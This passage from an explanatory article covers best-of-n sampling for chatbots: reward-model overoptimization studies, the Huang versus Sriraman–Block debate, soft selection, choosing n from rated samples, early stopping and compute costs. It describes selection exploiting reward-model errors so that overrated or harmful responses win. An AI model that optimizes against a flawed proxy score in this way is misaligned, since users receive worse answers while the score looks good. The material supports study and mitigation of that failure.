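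With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and β was smaller. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. When the researchers switched to a chatbot with 6 billion parameters, selection gained less because the chatbot's responses were already better without it. The gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence, so in this test the best n depended little on the size of the chatbot.

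The study's main weakness is its gold model. It is a language model from the same family as the reward models it evaluates, so they may share errors that people would notice. Gao and colleagues also note that the experiment omits a second source of overoptimization, the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. The true peak for human users could come earlier.

### How training data moves the peak

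Gao and colleagues did not find an equally clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simple model in which the qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses, and nothing is known about the quality of any other response. The best of k normal draws is at most about √(2 log k) standard deviations above average, so the data can support only a limited gain, however cleverly a method uses them. The divergence K sets a second limit. Together they give

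gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, the divergence limit is 1.92σ. A perfect selector would gain 1.77σ, so the limit is fairly tight.

According to this result, sampling more responses stops helping once the divergence K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Beyond that point the limit on the gain stays flat, although with a real reward model the gain may shrink. Since the divergence also grows with the logarithm of n, a developer with ten times as much relevant data could in theory sample about ten times as many responses before the gain stalls.

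The experiment updated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest gold score across all numbers of responses sampled.

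For the smallest reward model, the peak gain was almost exactly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while lines in √M and M fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. For the two larger reward models, the predicted formula, √(log M), fitted better than log M by a clearer margin when the labels had no noise. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. √(log M) grows by only 40% as M rises from 600 to 300,000, though the measured gain may grow by a different percentage because the fitted line has an intercept.

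### Whether best-of-n is a sound rule

Huang and colleagues criticized best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), and Sriraman and Block defended it in 2026. Block co-wrote both papers. Their results do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High mean true reward | High win rate |
| What must be small | The squared error of the reward model's scores | The share of random pairs that the reward model misorders |
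| Verdict on well-tuned best-of-n | Not optimal in general, but optimal when every answer is right or wrong | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

Whether the goal is high mean quality or a high win rate makes the biggest difference. Suppose ordinary responses are worth 0 to 10 points, one response in 1,000 is harmful and worth −1,000, and the reward model always ranks a harmful response first. Best-of-16 then returns a harmful response 1.6% of the time, which lowers mean quality by about 16 points but the win rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. A method that avoids rare, extreme errors therefore has a large advantage in mean quality but almost none in win rate.

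Sriraman and Block argue for win rate because reward models learn from choices rather than numbers. Their argument is convincing for everyday requests but weaker for medical or legal advice, where one disastrous answer can matter more than many slight improvements.

Their guarantee also shows how n can be too large. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n's win rate can fall short of a better chatbot's by

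n × ε + the penalty for a pool too small to contain responses as good as the better chatbot's,

where ε is the share of random pairs that the reward model misorders. The first term reflects the limit described earlier, that selection can make a rare error up to n times as common.

For real reward models, this guarantee is too loose to help choose n. If a reward model misorders 20% of pairs, the first term is already 80 percentage points at n = 4. Actual errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, and the tests with human raters described earlier found clear gains with 16 and 64 responses.

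Sriraman and Block also report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated alternative in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. Both groups agree that too large an n can do harm, but neither offers a way to find the right n from the scores alone.

### Selecting less strictly

Soft selection draws the response at random from the pool, with chances proportional to e^(s × score). Raising s favors high-scoring responses more strongly, from equal chances for every response at s = 0 to ordinary best-of-n when s is very large. With a pool of 400 in the opening example and s = 2, soft selection would return a good response about 70% of the time and an overrated one about 8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for an overrated one under best-of-400.

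This protection depends on the size of the error. If the reward model gave the overrated responses a score of 10 instead of 3, soft selection would almost always choose one when the pool contained any. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with soft selection and found that the peak gain still depended on how much data the reward model had learned from, in nearly the same way as before (R² of 0.991 for the smallest reward model).

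Huang and colleagues' alternative penalizes choosing responses that the original chatbot would rarely write. Sriraman and Block derive a simpler rule from a different penalty. The software samples N responses, keeps the top N/L by score, and returns one of those at random. The developer sets L, and no response can become much more than L times as likely as it was from the original chatbot, however large N is.

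With N = 400 and L = 16, the software would choose at random among the top 25 responses. In the opening example, these 25 include two overrated responses on average, so the user would receive an overrated response 8% of the time and a good one 92% of the time, however high the overrated responses scored. Best-of-16 gives almost the same result with one twenty-fifth of the samples. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule doesn't get worse as N grows, but the developer still has to choose L, which is as hard as choosing n. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method.

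### Choosing n from held-out judgments

If neither the scores nor the theory can identify the right n, someone has to rate responses. The simplest way is to rate every response in each pool and apply the subset estimator described earlier. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to evaluate each value of n with only one rated response per prompt, which a company might already have from user feedback.

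1. The chatbot writes extra responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Nobody has to rate these.
2. The software finds F, the share of extra responses that score lower than the rated one.
3. It multiplies the rating by n × F^(n − 1), the factor by which best-of-n would make that response more likely.
4. It averages the results over all prompts.

With n = 8, a rated response that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.06. The same extra responses can be used for every n. To reduce noise, the full method uses a model that predicts ratings and applies the weights only to that model's errors. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

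Picking the n with the highest estimated gain is risky, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high by chance. The researchers therefore calculate a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single response for each n, and choose the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, they choose n = 1. For example, suppose the estimated gain is 3 points with a margin of error of 4 at n = 64, and 2 points with a margin of error of 1 at n = 8. The lower bounds are −1 and 1, so they would choose n = 8.

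The experiment tested three small chatbots on GSM8K with two reward models, an older one from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) and a newer one from Skywork. With OASST, the mean score of the selected answers kept rising with the number of responses sampled (n), while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table shows the change in accuracy on the test questions relative to a single response, in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over 100 repetitions, each using one rated response per prompt for 3,973 prompts.

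| Reward model and chatbot | Always n = 256 | n with the highest estimate | n with the highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

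The reward model mattered far more than the number of responses sampled (n). Selecting from 256 responses gained Gemma 23.7 points with Skywork and 4.2 with OASST. For Qwen with OASST, it was best not to select at all. The lower-bound rule still picked a harmful n in 14% of repetitions, compared with 73% for picking the n with the highest estimate.

When the reward model is good, the lower-bound rule's caution reduces the gain. With Skywork, the rule gained 0.9 to 3.1 points less than always using 256 responses. A cruder rule that used the predicted ratings without correcting them gained more than the lower-bound rule in five of the six cases. But in a simulation where the predictions were badly wrong, the cruder rule chose n = 256 and did harm every time, while the lower-bound rule never did harm.

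The method loses precision as n grows, because the estimate comes to depend on only the few rated responses with very high scores. At n = 256, the 3,973 ratings gave about as much precision as 25 equally weighted ones, and the 95% confidence intervals were 13 to 36 points wide. Schweisthal and colleagues also describe a version for choices between two responses, which would let a developer estimate human win rates, but their experiments cover only numerical ratings.

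### Stopping when a response is good enough

A fixed n treats every prompt alike. Another approach is to sample in small batches and stop once a response is acceptable. An ordinary reward model can't support this, because its scores have no fixed zero point and only say which response is better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this problem by letting annotators reject all the responses they see. Rejection has a score of 0, and the chance that an annotator chooses response i is

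P(choose i) = e^(rᵢ) / (1 + sum of e^(r) over all the responses shown).

If two responses score 1 and −1, the model predicts that people will choose the first 67% of the time, the second 9% of the time, and neither 24% of the time. A score above zero means people would accept the response more often than reject it.

Developers can save time by having the software return the first response that meets this threshold. They can also improve reliability by setting a stricter threshold and passing the user to a person when no response meets it, much as GopherCite replied "I don't know" when all its scores were low.

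In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that ordinary best-of-n wrongly accepted more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. On hard prompts, this happens because each extra response is another chance for a mistake. If every response is bad and each has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, at least one of 32 passes 81% of the time. The stricter version of their method cut wrong acceptances by 70%, and the faster version sped up generation by more than 22% on average. The speed test used the sentiment of film reviews, a much narrower task than answering whatever a chatbot's users ask.

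### What each extra response costs

Best-of-n generates n responses and scores each one. Scoring is usually faster than generating, since the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the chatbot generates them one after another. But a reward model as large as the chatbot still does roughly as much arithmetic per token, so a small reward model saves a lot of computation if it ranks responses well enough.

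The same computation could instead be used to run a larger chatbot. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues compared combinations of model size and n, and found that the best use of a given amount of computation usually involved choosing among a moderate number of answers. They used three efficient combinations: 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters times n, the largest combination takes about 3,700 times as much as the smallest. Most of the increase comes from the model, which is 230 times larger, while n is only 16 times larger.

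Early rejection saves computation by dropping weak responses before they are finished. Suppose a chatbot starts 64 responses of 400 tokens each, drops half of them after 100 tokens, and half of the rest after 200. It writes 12,800 tokens instead of 25,600. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes two such methods. Speculative Rejection scores partial responses and drops the lowest, while ST-BoN keeps the response whose early internal states are most similar to those of the others. Early rejection can drop a response that starts poorly but ends well, and a reward model trained on finished responses may score partial ones inaccurately.

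Adaptive methods save computation by varying the number of responses per prompt. Some train a model to predict which prompts will gain most from more samples and then divide a fixed budget among them, which works for a large batch of prompts but not for a single user waiting for a reply. Others sample one response at a time and stop when the expected gain from another no longer justifies the computation. If u is the share of the chatbot's possible responses that score lower than the best one so far, one more sample raises u by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If that average gain must be at least half a percentage point to justify another sample, the software should stop once u exceeds 90%, which takes ten samples on average.

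Sampling one at a time makes the user wait for each response in turn. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches. A batch of N₂ further responses raises u on average by

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N₂ + 1)) / (N₂ + 1).

The software draws a second batch of responses only if the expected improvement is worth more than the extra computation and the expected wait. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, because whatever slowed the first, such as a busy server or a long prompt, will probably slow the second too.

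For example, if the best of the first batch has u = 0.85, four more responses would raise it by 3.9 percentage points on average. Suppose the developer counts each second of waiting as a loss of 1 point and each extra response as a loss of 0.2 points. The second batch is then worthwhile if it takes less than about 3.1 seconds, so the software would generate it at quiet times but return the best response from the first batch at busy times. Waiting matters to users, since deliberately slowing replies by a second shortened conversations on the Chai app.

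In tests with simulated delays, the two-batch method matched ordinary best-of-n's reward with less computation and waiting combined. Reacting to the measured delay saved at least as much as using a fixed threshold, and it saved more when delays varied widely and when the first batch's delay predicted the second's well. The savings might be smaller in a live service.

Because u is only a rank, it also doesn't distinguish a prompt whose responses are all equally good from one whose responses differ greatly. The rule would therefore draw just as many samples for the first prompt, where selection cannot gain anything. Every method in this group that relies on the reward model's scores can also stop too early if the reward model overrates a response.

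### Training on selected responses

Developers can train the chatbot on selected responses, so that they do the selection once instead of at every reply. Suppose they select from 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, which takes 160,000 generations. Serving best-of-16 takes 15 extra generations per reply so, not counting the training itself, this approach uses less compute after about 10,700 replies, which a popular chatbot serves within minutes.

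The saving in computation is only worthwhile if the trained chatbot keeps the gain from selection. In the AlpacaFarm test with human judges, it kept about a fifth of that gain, which is small enough to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning, which also moves the extra computation into training, did at least as well as selection.

Training also makes mistakes harder to undo. If best-of-64 returns too many overrated responses, a developer can switch to best-of-8 the same day, but a chatbot that has learned to write overrated responses needs new training. A chatbot that imitated best-of-64 perfectly would return overrated responses as often as best-of-64 does, so developers need to choose n just as carefully before they train.
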